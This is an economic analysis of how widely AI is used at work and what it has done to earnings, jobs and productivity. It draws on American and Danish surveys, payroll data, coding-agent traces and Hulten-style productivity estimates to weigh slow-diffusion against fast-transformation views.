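Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the main American survey of individual use. They ask employed adults aged 18 to 64, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share answering yes rose from 31% in late 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. However, Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the same survey, gives 40.5% for August.

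Each round has roughly 4,500 respondents, so sampling error alone would not usually produce a fall of almost five points. It is still only one result, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that one series shows a decrease in work use while Gallup's shows continued growth. Heavy use seems to be growing quickly. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the share of adults who use AI at least six days a week, at work or elsewhere, rose from 8% in March to 19% in August.

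The share of workers who use AI also depends on how often someone must use it to count as a user. In a February Gallup survey of 23,717 employees, half said they had used AI at work at some point in the year, but 28% said they used it at least weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports the same weekly figure from a two-year study by Gallup and two partners.

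Around the end of 2025, about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, but only 32% worked at firms that reported using any AI in the Census survey. So some employees probably used it at firms whose representative had answered no. Surveys of workers can detect this use, and in Denmark, economists have linked such surveys to pay records.

### Looking for traces in public code

Researchers can measure the use of coding agents without surveys, using the same kind of public traces as Demirer and colleagues. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for signs of 63 agents, such as instruction files for an agent and commits that listed one as a co-author. To exclude toy or abandoned projects, they required at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and ten "stars" from other users, as well as a commit in the previous three months.

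Between 22% and 29% of the projects showed signs of an agent on 21 February 2026, and 32% to 38% did by the end of May. Agents had been rare at the start of 2025, so they reached about a third of these projects in less than a year and a half.

The researchers checked about 400 examples of each kind of trace by hand and found that at most 2% were clearly wrong, so false alarms are not a serious problem. Missed use is more likely, since developers can turn off the marks that agents leave. The list of projects also dates from August 2025, so it leaves out newer ones, and the researchers found that younger projects were more likely to use agents. One file or one commit is enough for a project to count, so the 38% is the share of projects where somebody has used an agent. The share of code that agents write could be much lower or, in a few projects, much higher.

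The table shows the latest figure from each kind of source.

| Source | What counts as use | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey of firms | "Super Intelligence or SI" (formerly AI) "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% of firms |
| Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives | The firm actively uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69% of firms, four countries |
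| Ramp's payment data | The firm paid for an AI product or service | September 2026 | More than half of firms in the index |
| Bick and colleagues' survey of workers | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | August 2026 | 40.5% of workers |
| Same survey, hours | Time spent actively using generative AI last week | August 2026 | 5.3% of work hours |
| Gallup survey of workers | Use of AI in one's job at least weekly | February 2026 | 28% of workers |
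| Robbes and colleagues' search of public code | Any trace of a coding agent | End of May 2026 | 32% to 38% of projects |

### How half of workers can mean a twentieth of the hours

Debates about adoption often mix up the share of people who have tried AI, the share of working time in which they use it, and the share of firms that have reorganised their work around it. The share of people who have tried AI can be ten times the share of working time, as the next table shows with invented numbers for 100 people who each work 40 hours a week.

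| How often they use AI at work | People | Hours of use each per week | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every workday, two hours a day | 15 | 10 | 150 |
| Two days a week, one hour a day | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Less than weekly | 15 | 0 in a typical week | 0 |
| Never | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 190 of 4,000 |

Half of these people use AI for their jobs, but in less than 5% of all working hours. The real figures look similar. In November 2025, according to Allen, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, 35% had used it in the past week, and 12% had used it every day that week. In the August survey, workers used AI in 5.3% of all working hours, which is about five hours a week for each user if users work 40 hours. The executives in the four-country survey used it for 1.5 hours a week on average.

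Workers in Bick and colleagues' survey also estimate how much time AI saves them, and in August the savings came to 2.1% of all work hours. If that is right, work that took 5.3 hours with AI would have taken 7.4 hours without it, about 1.4 times as long. METR's first trial, however, gave good reason to distrust workers' own estimates. In a separate Census survey of workers, 30% of those who had used AI in the previous week thought it had saved them three hours or more, 10% thought it had saved them no time, and 3% thought they had lost time, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026).

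The share of hours spent using AI has not clearly grown this year. It was 5.2% in January and February (TechInformed) and 6.3% in May (Nordqvist 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*), before falling to 5.3%. This share measures depth of use better than the number of users does, but it will become less useful as agents spread. Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* that users report the time they spend *actively* using AI. Someone who spends ten minutes instructing an agent, which then works for three hours, would report ten minutes. If agents took over a large part of office work in this way, reported hours of use could fall.

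Hours of use are low partly because many workers don't use AI even when others doing very similar work do. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". Workers use generative AI in many occupations, but in most of them fewer than half do. Something other than the models' capability must therefore be holding many workers back. Habit, training and employers' rules are plausible reasons, and slow diffusion would involve all three. But the gap between colleagues also means that use could rise a long way without any new invention or change in the kind of work people do.

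### Firms that have reorganised

Reorganisation matters most for the slow-diffusion view, but no figure in the table measures it. The closest measure is the number of business functions in which a firm uses AI. The Census Bureau's extra questions covered 15 functions, such as marketing, customer service and human resources. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer. Only 18% of firms used AI at all, so about 8% of all firms (0.43 × 18%) used it in four or more.

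A firm can use AI in four functions without changing how any of them works, so the share of firms that have reorganised broadly is probably well below 8%. This measure would, however, miss a firm that rebuilt a single department around AI and left the others alone. Nine in ten of the executives reported that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years, which also suggests that deep change is rare.

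### Computers, the internet and electricity

Measured by the share of people who use it, generative AI has spread unusually fast. According to the Harvard tracker, it reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. Work use reached that level about three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, which implies that computers took roughly a decade. Three years after launch, a much larger share of adults used generative AI than had used computers or the early commercial internet at the same point.

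The comparison is fair in that it covers use at work for both technologies. But employers had to buy a computer for each desk, whereas workers can use a chatbot on equipment they already have. AI has spread quickly partly because the technologies it runs on had already spread, more slowly, before it.

Today's headline figures for AI use are like the share of factories that used any electric power, even for a few lamps. The delay of nearly 40 years that Narayanan and Kapoor cite was in redesigning factories, so the fair comparison is with the small share of firms that have reorganised around AI, not with the 40% of workers who use it. The 5.3% of hours and the narrow range of functions in which firms use AI both support their argument that quick uptake is not diffusion.

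Someone who holds the fast-transformation view can reply that agents will need much less reorganisation than electric motors did, because an agent can read a company's documents, use its existing software and take instructions in ordinary language, much as a new employee would. The public code gives this reply some support. Agents spread within months in these projects, and Robbes and colleagues were surprised to find that large, mature projects had adopted them about as often as small ones. The main preparation was often a text file that explains the project's conventions to the agent.

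Software is also the most favourable case, since agents can test their own work and developers choose their own tools. Even in software, the firms in Chen and Stratton's data had to move people from coding to review before much of the extra code became finished work. The reply may well be right about how quickly firms can start using agents, but there is less evidence that firms can benefit fully without other changes.

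### Levels of use that would be awkward for each view

Wide but light use is consistent with both views, so even if half of US firms reported using AI, that would do little to show which is right. The share in Census data has risen by about eight percentage points a year since November 2025, and at that pace it would reach half in the autumn of 2029.

A rapid rise in depth of use would be harder to reconcile with the slow-diffusion view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect 2027 to look much like 2025. If workers were using AI in 20% of their hours by the end of 2027, the share would have doubled about every eight months, which would count against their view. Half of all firms using AI in most of their business functions by the end of 2028 would be stronger evidence against it, because they expect adaptation on that scale to take decades.

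Today's low figures are consistent with the fast-transformation view, because the cheap AI remote worker forecast in *AI 2027* is not due until July 2027. Proponents would have to explain why employers were ignoring a cheaper and better worker if that product went on sale on schedule but, by the end of 2029, AI still accounted for less than 10% of working hours and agents finished few tasks alone. If the product came late, they could fairly extend the 2029 deadline by the same amount.

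Low adoption among existing firms could also hide a transformation if new firms run largely by agents were taking their customers. Surveys would detect this only if they weighted firms by output, since the new firms might have almost no staff. Firms' plans might give an earlier signal. Last winter, 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by late July 21.8% were. These forecasts would be more useful if the bureau also asked what share of a firm's tasks agents complete without a person working alongside them.

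## Earnings, hours and jobs after adoption

If AI makes people more productive, the gain should eventually change their earnings, their hours or how many of them employers need. Few surveys about AI link to pay records, so researchers can seldom check this. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked the two for Danish workers and found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch.

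### The Danish surveys

Statistics Denmark can survey every Dane through a digital mailbox and match the answers to monthly records of that person's earnings, hours and occupation. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed most likely to have early effects, including software developers, teachers, accountants and office clerks. About 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces replied. Some had received randomly assigned rewards for taking part, which let the researchers check that eager and reluctant respondents gave similar answers.

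Many workers had started using chatbots without any help from their employer. At workplaces that offered no encouragement, training or in-house chatbot, 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7% used one daily. At workplaces that offered all three, 93% had used one for work and 28% used one daily.

In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard put the average time saving at 3%, but among users at workplaces with all three kinds of support, 19% said they saved over an hour on each day they used a chatbot.

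### Comparing changes in pay

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than non-users whose employers did not. They had also earned about 9% more before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots don't explain the gap. Difference-in-differences removes this gap by comparing changes in pay. Suppose non-users' monthly pay rose from 100 to 106 and users' pay rose from 109 to 115.5. Both groups gained about 6%, so the estimated effect of using a chatbot is about zero.

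Humlum and Vestergaard made this comparison for every month from 2021 to 2024 with a regression that can be simplified to

log(earnings) = a + c + β × U + ε

Here a is a fixed level for each worker, which captures lasting differences such as ability. The term c adjusts for occupation, age, gender and experience, separately in each month. U is 1 for chatbot users and 0 for non-users, and ε is what the equation doesn't explain. The regression estimates a separate β for each month and sets it to zero in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The β for December 2024 is therefore the change in the pay gap between users and non-users since November 2022.

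Users' pay was already growing slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT, which could bias the comparison. A second version of the regression subtracts this trend and estimates separate effects for 2023 and 2024. The first version rules out effects above 3%, and the second rules out those above 2%. Subtracting a trend can also remove part of an effect that builds up slowly, so 3% is the safer limit.

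The researchers compared workplaces in the same way, setting those that encouraged chatbots against those that did not.

| Outcome | Change relative to the comparison group | Effects ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings and hours of chatbot users | None | Above 2% |
| Total hours at workplaces that encourage chatbots | None | Above 2% |
| Share of workers aged 22 to 25 at those workplaces | None | Above a third of a percentage point |
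| Monthly hiring and departures at those workplaces | None | Above 0.5% of employment |
| Users' work in their latest occupation | More, by about 4% of a full-time job | |

Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on the earnings of daily users, people who adopted ChatGPT within its first year, or people who reported saving more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations showed a clear effect, although the estimates for single occupations are much less precise.

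### Where the saved time went

When asked directly, 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. The average reported effect was between 0% and 0.5%, depending on occupation and employer policy. These answers imply that at most about a sixth of the 3% time saving passed through to pay.

The pay records alone could not have established this. If half of a 3% time saving had reached pay, earnings would have risen by 1.5%, and the records only rule out effects above 2%. They do rule out full pass-through for the average user, provided that the reported time savings are right. METR's first trial showed how wrong such reports can be, and if the real saving was smaller than 3%, finding no effect on earnings would be less surprising.

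Most users (85%) said they put the time they saved into other tasks. Some of these tasks existed only because of AI. At workplaces with no support for chatbots, 8% of users had taken on new tasks, compared with roughly twice that share at workplaces with support. About 35% of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output or making sure its use followed rules, and another 26% was fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing a usage policy.

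Some of this work doesn't make anyone more productive. Many teachers reported having to detect homework written by AI, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of AI. If a tool saves a teacher an hour of lesson planning but students' use of it adds an hour of checking, the school has no net gain to reward with higher pay.

Users changed occupations more than non-users, most clearly into IT support and to some extent into office work. There was no such difference among teachers and accountants, whose jobs require years of education. Chatbots may have helped people enter jobs in which they lacked experience, as the larger gains for novices would suggest. But people who had just changed jobs may also have been more likely to use chatbots because they found them unusually useful.

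Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for AI users who switched occupations than for other employed Danes. This is weak evidence that AI raised their pay, because the comparison group consists mostly of people who stayed in the same occupation. Comparing them with non-users who switched would have been more informative.

### What a precise zero leaves open

The Danish data end in December 2024, two months before Anthropic previewed Claude Code, so the study measured the effects of chatbots, not agents that can complete long tasks. It rules out the idea that giving office workers a chatbot quickly changes their pay, but its results can't be extrapolated to tools that work differently.

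Pay may also take time to adjust, because most workers in the study negotiate it once a year. Someone who started using a chatbot in spring 2024 might have had only one negotiation before the data ended. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since early adopters had more time to negotiate and their pay didn't rise either. Marketers and software developers, who often negotiate individually, did no better than teachers, whose pay depends on collective agreements.

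Employers or customers may have received the gains. An employer has little reason to pay a chatbot user more if any replacement could use the same chatbot. Humlum and Vestergaard's financial data on the firms ended in 2022, so they could not test whether profits rose. Some workers may also have benefited through easier or more interesting work.

Difference-in-differences also misses any effect that users and non-users share. If AI lowered demand for all marketers and everyone's pay fell by 5%, the gap between users and non-users would stay the same and the estimate would be zero. The researchers looked for signs of this and found that almost no non-users thought AI had affected their earnings, and that the 11 occupations together kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark. A large shared effect is therefore unlikely, though a small one could have gone undetected.

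The workplace comparison is weaker evidence than its narrow intervals suggest, because workers in both groups used chatbots. Where employers encouraged chatbot use but took no other measures, 18% of workers used one daily, compared with 7% where employers took no measures. If each daily user reduced the need for labour by a tenth of a job, for example, the extra 11 percentage points of daily users would reduce employment by only 1.1%, which the study could not distinguish from zero. The study of software firms had a similar problem, since its intervals included sizeable cuts in engineering jobs.

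### Young workers in exposed occupations

An average of zero can also hide losses in a small group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such losses in records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could help with.

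Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022. In the other three it grew by about 10%. The headline figure, a shortfall of 19%, combines the two:

1 − (0.89 / 1.10) ≈ 0.19

The number of young people in exposed jobs fell by 11%, less than the 19% shortfall, and total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and employment across all ages grew by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

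The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they laid more of them off. Base pay changed little. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and has grown since. It is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and young workers' employment showed no similar decline where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

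The result seems at odds with the experiments in which AI helped novices most. If a beginner with AI can do the work of someone with months more experience, employers might hire more beginners, or they could give the beginner's tasks to the AI and keep the experienced person to check the results. The payroll data fit the second possibility better, if AI is the cause at all.

### Whether AI caused the gap

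Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. They tried to account for other explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The next table shows how employment of 22-to-25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. It uses a sample of firms observed since 2018, and the intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

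| Adjustment | Relative change in employment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, so critics suggested them as the cause. The same three economists replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that higher rates affect overall employment but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. The table supports them on interest rates, but less so on remote work. Another research team, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the pattern.

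Education is a more serious difficulty, because adjusting for it halves the estimate and leaves an interval that includes zero. The adjustment would be right if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, had hurt young graduates. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect. The data do not show which is true.

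The timing is also ambiguous. Employment of young people in exposed jobs rose sharply during the pandemic relative to other jobs, then fell by about 13 percentage points between mid-2020 and November 2022. It has fallen by a further 17 points since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that a return to normal would have stopped in late 2022, when relative employment was back at its pre-pandemic level. But both declines average about five points a year, so the fall did not accelerate when ChatGPT arrived. If AI explains the later decline, its effect must have begun as the pandemic correction ended and continued at nearly the same rate.

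The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP payroll sample but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with an interval from a 5.5-point fall to a 1.1-point rise. The two sources show similar gaps, both above 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The payroll finding is therefore more credible for white-collar industries than for the whole economy.

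Denmark provides the most direct test of AI's role, because Humlum and Vestergaard know which employers encourage workers to use chatbots. Early-career employment fell in several exposed occupations there too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. They calculate that the workplaces encouraging chatbots could account for at most 0.14 percentage points of the roughly 0.6-point drop in young workers' share of jobs.

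This counts against AI as the main cause in Denmark up to the end of 2024. Employers may still have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, as even firms that had not adopted it could have done. Firms are anonymous in the ADP data, so researchers cannot use that data to repeat the Danish test. Young workers in exposed jobs fell furthest behind in the American states where people use Claude most, but those states differ from the others in many other ways.

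### Call centres

Customer support is a good place to look for job losses, because employers adopted AI there early and a large study had already measured its effect. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters. Before that run, it had not fallen year on year in any quarter since 2009.

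The decline in call-centre jobs began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, these jobs grew in line with other office jobs before ChatGPT's release but stalled or fell afterwards, while other office jobs kept growing. Of the workers there who left call-centre jobs, 10.8% moved to technical support, software or similar roles with higher typical pay. Half moved to other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

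The Philippines is an exception. Its contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employ 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). AI may have helped by making it easier for people to serve customers in another language. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. Job growth there can therefore coincide with job losses elsewhere. Neither figure shows what would have happened without AI.

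The call-centre industry has lost 5.3% of its workers in about two and a half years. If every call centre had matched the 15% productivity gain in the customer-support study, and customers had asked for the same amount of help, the industry would have needed 13% fewer workers (1 − 1/1.15). That study tested a tool based on GPT-3, and far better models have since become available. Either many call centres have not made the gain or demand has grown. Both explanations fit the slow-diffusion view, but the losses have been getting larger, and the latest quarter's loss was the largest so far.

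### When continued zeros would count

Near-zero effects by the end of 2024 were very likely on either view, since even *AI 2027* doesn't describe turmoil in the job market for junior programmers until late 2026. If we put the probability of the Danish result at roughly 97% on the slow-diffusion view and 90% on the fast-transformation view, the result moves even odds only to 52:48 in favour of slow diffusion.

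The shortfall in young workers' jobs slightly favours the fast-transformation view. It appeared before the date given in *AI 2027*, in the kind of job named in that scenario, and it is still growing. But a firm can stop hiring juniors without reorganising, so this is one of the few large effects that could come early even if diffusion is slow. Doubts about what caused the shortfall weaken this evidence further.

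The same estimate of zero effect would mean more if it persisted. The next table gives rough probabilities that, up to each date, repeated studies will have found no effect above 2% on users' earnings or hours, or on total employment in exposed occupations. Total employment matters because a comparison between users and non-users would not show a transformation that affected both equally.

| Zeros continue until the end of | Probability on the slow-diffusion view | Probability on the fast-transformation view | Ratio |
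|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 97% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 2026 | 93% | 75% | 1.2 |
| 2028 | 80% | 25% | 3.2 |
| 2029 | 75% | 10% | 7.5 |

Each row includes the earlier ones, so the ratios should not be multiplied together. The large step between 2026 and 2028 reflects the cheap AI remote worker that *AI 2027* expects in July 2027, 27 months after the scenario came out. At 75% of the scenario's pace, which is the AI Futures Project's own estimate of progress, it would take 36 months, until April 2028. Employers would then have had the product for most of a year by the end of 2028, so estimates of zero up to that date would be clear evidence against the fast-transformation view, and strong evidence if they continued through the end of 2029.

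If no such product were on sale by then, the zeros would be evidence against the forecast of when AI can replace remote workers, but they would provide little evidence about how quickly employers respond once it can.

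## From time saved to national productivity

Pay records show only what has already happened, so to predict how much AI will add to national output, economists scale up the time savings found in trials. The main inputs to their formula are the share of work AI affects and the saving on that work.

### Hulten's theorem

The formula is a version of a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Applied to AI, it is

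productivity gain ≈ s × c

Here s is the share of the economy's costs that goes on the tasks AI affects, and c is the share of those costs that AI saves. If drafting letters makes up 2% of all costs and AI makes it 30% cheaper, the gain is 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6%. This is a gain in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour, machines, buildings and all other inputs combined. Labour productivity, the more familiar measure, is output per hour worked.

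The formula requires no information about who uses the letters or what people do with the time they save. If firms already divide their resources sensibly, moving a few resources to other uses adds little value, so the direct saving is nearly the whole gain. This reasoning holds only for small changes.

### Acemoglu's small estimate

The best-known application is *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, in which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) multiplied four inputs to estimate the productivity gain over ten years.

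| Step | Figure | Source or calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | Ratings of which tasks language models could speed up |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | A cost study of computer vision |
| Share of work affected (s) | 4.6% | 0.199 × 0.23 |
| Labour cost saved on an affected task | 27% | Average of two early experiments |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 53.5% | Industry data |
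| Total cost saved (c) | 14.4% | 0.27 × 0.535 |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 0.046 × 0.144 |

The 27% is the average of Noy and Zhang's 40% cut in writing time and a 14% gain from an early version of the customer-support study. The 14% is a rise in issues resolved per hour, equivalent to a 12% cut in time, but correcting this lowers the average by only one point. Acemoglu also expected AI to save less on tasks with no clear measure of success, which the early experiments had mostly avoided, so he reduced the estimate to 0.53%.

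Experiments supply only one of the four inputs, the share of labour saved on the affected tasks. Even if AI saved all of that labour, the gain would be only about 2.5%. The result depends much more on the 4.6%, which is based on a 23% figure for image-recognition systems. A firm often has to build such a system for one particular use, whereas it can use the same language model for many kinds of work.

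The August survey of American workers offers a rough check on Acemoglu's estimates. The workers' answers imply that AI was already involved in about 7% of the work and cut the time for that work by 28%, a saving almost identical to Acemoglu's figure. If these reports are right, AI affects more work after four years than Acemoglu expected after ten, although some of this use may not be profitable.

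### A larger estimate from Claude conversations

In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory used records of actual use instead of the early experiments. They sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by 80%, a fivefold speedup.

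They matched the conversations to O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and weighted each task by time and pay. They assumed no gain for tasks missing from the sample. Assuming that the whole economy adopts current models within ten years, they calculated that labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, roughly doubling its recent rate. They did not present this as a forecast, since models will improve and adoption may be uneven.

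METR reduces the calculation to one line. People regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of wages, so the gain is

0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

METR gives this as roughly 17%, which spread over ten years produces the 1.8% a year. The natural logarithm, ln, accounts for people doing more of a task when it takes less time, assuming they do 1% more of it for each 1% fall in the time. This makes little difference for small savings, but it doubles the result for a saving of 80%, which makes a task five times as fast, because ln 5 is 1.61, about twice 0.8.

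Tamkin and McCrory's estimate implies that total factor productivity would rise by 1.1% a year, or about 11% over ten years. The ten-year figure is 17 times Acemoglu's, and the next table shows where the difference comes from.

| Input | Acemoglu | Tamkin and McCrory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | 11% | 2.4 |
| Time or labour cost saved | 27% | 80% | 3.0 |
| Effect of using the logarithm | None | 1.61 instead of 0.8 | 2.0 |
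| Labour's share | 0.535 | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | About 11% | 17 |

The assumption about future adoption therefore accounts for less of the gap than the time saved and the logarithm do. The 80% time saving is also the weakest input. When Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, its estimates correlated at 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This supports using Claude to rank tasks by length, but it doesn't test the estimates of time spent with AI, which also miss much of the time people spend checking and correcting the output after the conversation ends. According to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*, Anthropic has since lowered its estimate from 1.8 percentage points to about 1.0 to allow for tasks on which Claude fails.

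### Why an 80% saving may not apply to the whole task

METR mainly objects that each O*NET task is a group of tasks, and people use AI for the ones where it helps most. One O*NET entry, for example, covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements. Suppose a secretary spends ten hours a week on this work, including one hour writing memos from material someone else supplied. AI saves 80% of the time on those memos and none on the rest.

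AI then saves 48 minutes of the secretary's old work, or 8% of the ten hours. But every conversation with Claude is about a memo, so the records show a saving of 80%. Applying that figure to the whole entry gives a saving of eight hours. The secretary may also write more memos now that they are quick, which would make the entry look even more important in the records.

METR concludes that the 17% is probably too high, even though an estimate weighted by the tasks people did before AI would normally be too low. *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, by Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, later tried different assumptions about how well one task can replace another, but METR notes that it still applied a single speedup to each O*NET entry.

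The same shift towards quick tasks may explain part of the gap between people's impressions and the national statistics. Cunningham and Whitfill note that workers report feeling two to ten times as productive with AI, while GDP growth remains modest. They suggest that much of the time saved is on tasks of little value.

### The productivity J-curve

A real gain can also be missing from the statistics for a while. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains that national accounts include the cost of redesigning work and retraining staff but mostly leave out what this effort creates, because firms don't buy or sell better ways of working. Measured productivity therefore falls or stagnates first and rises later, in the shape of a J.

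In this invented example, a firm has 100 workers, and AI makes each of them 2% faster before any reorganisation.

| Period | Workers making products | Workers redesigning the work | Output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| During the redesign | 95 | 5 | 97 | 0.97 |
| After the redesign | 100 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 |

In the second period, a field experiment would correctly find that AI makes workers faster, while the firm's accounts would show a 3% fall in productivity. For computer hardware and software, the three economists estimated that counting these hidden investments would make US total factor productivity 15.9% higher than the official figure by the end of 2017.

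Weak early productivity statistics are therefore compatible with both views. The low part of the J-curve could last for decades if the slow-diffusion view is right, while on the fast-transformation view, any reorganisation now under way would hide some of the gain from today's tools.

But the J-curve can hide only a limited gain. To hide a 5% rise in output per hour, firms would have to devote about 5% of their labour to reorganising. That is unlikely, because few American firms use AI in more than three business functions. If nobody can find the investment, a flat productivity figure is more likely to mean that the gain is small.

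### Productivity in the United States and Europe

American productivity growth is strong but has not clearly sped up over the past year. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out farms and government, grew at an annualised rate of 3.6%, or about 0.9% in the quarter itself, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over the full year it rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Productivity Institute gives 1.9% for the year to the third quarter of 2025, but the bureau later revised productivity for that period upwards.

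| Area | Period | Output | Hours | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, nonfarm business | Third quarter of 2026, annualised | +3.7% | +0.1% | +3.6% |
| Euro area, whole economy | Year to second quarter of 2026 | +1.2% | +0.7% | About +0.5% |
| EU, whole economy | Year to second quarter of 2026 | +1.4% | +0.8% | About +0.6% |

The European figures for output and hours come from Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.6% and employment up by 0.1%* (2026). Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% in the euro area* (2026) reports that GDP grew 1.3% in the euro area and 1.5% in the EU in the year to the third quarter, but Eurostat had not published hours for that quarter by early December. European employers can buy the same AI models as American employers, so access to AI alone has not produced rapid growth.

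Since late 2019, American productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. ChatGPT came out three years into the newer period, which makes it hard to credit AI with the difference. Economists who spoke to Marketplace for *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) pointed to strong spending and to slow growth in the labour force, which holds down hours, and none of them mentioned AI.

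The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* links the jump in US productivity in late 2025 to heavy business investment in AI. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), summarising a MarketWatch article, presents rising productivity as evidence that AI may be starting a period of faster growth. But investment in AI can raise output per hour without making anyone's work easier, for example if a company with few employees builds large data centres. A field experiment on office workers would not measure that effect.

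American workers say today's AI tools save them 2.1% of their work hours. If all of that time had become extra output, AI would have added roughly 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT's release. The true figure is probably lower, since workers tend to overestimate their savings.

An effect of that size is hard to detect because the statistics get revised. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its figures for hours worked in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025, but left its output figures unchanged. This revision and a new quarter of data raised its estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Over six years, the difference adds roughly 1% to the level of productivity, about half the size of the time savings workers report from AI.

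In the American data, hourly compensation after inflation rose 1.0% over the year, less than half as much as productivity, and labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI that replaced workers would lower labour's share, but so could many other changes.

### When the formula fails

Hulten's theorem describes small improvements to an economy that otherwise stays the same. The fast-transformation view is about AI that can do nearly all tasks, and the formula greatly understates the gains from such AI. Neither s nor c can exceed 1, so the gain given by s × c cannot exceed 100%. But if AI did every task at a tenth of the present cost, the same resources would produce ten times as much, a gain of 900%.

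The formula fails well before AI can do everything. Suppose AI did 90% of today's work for almost nothing, and everyone moved to the remaining 10%. They could do ten times as much of it, so output could rise tenfold even if every task were essential. The formula gives a gain of only 90%. Supporters of the slow-diffusion view could accept this arithmetic but reply that moving everyone into new work would take decades, and that the remaining 10% may depend on licences, land or physical skills that people can't easily acquire.

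Full automation would also change what limits growth. The formula takes the supply of labour as given, but if AI could do any job, a firm could expand its workforce by buying computers and use the income they generate to buy more.

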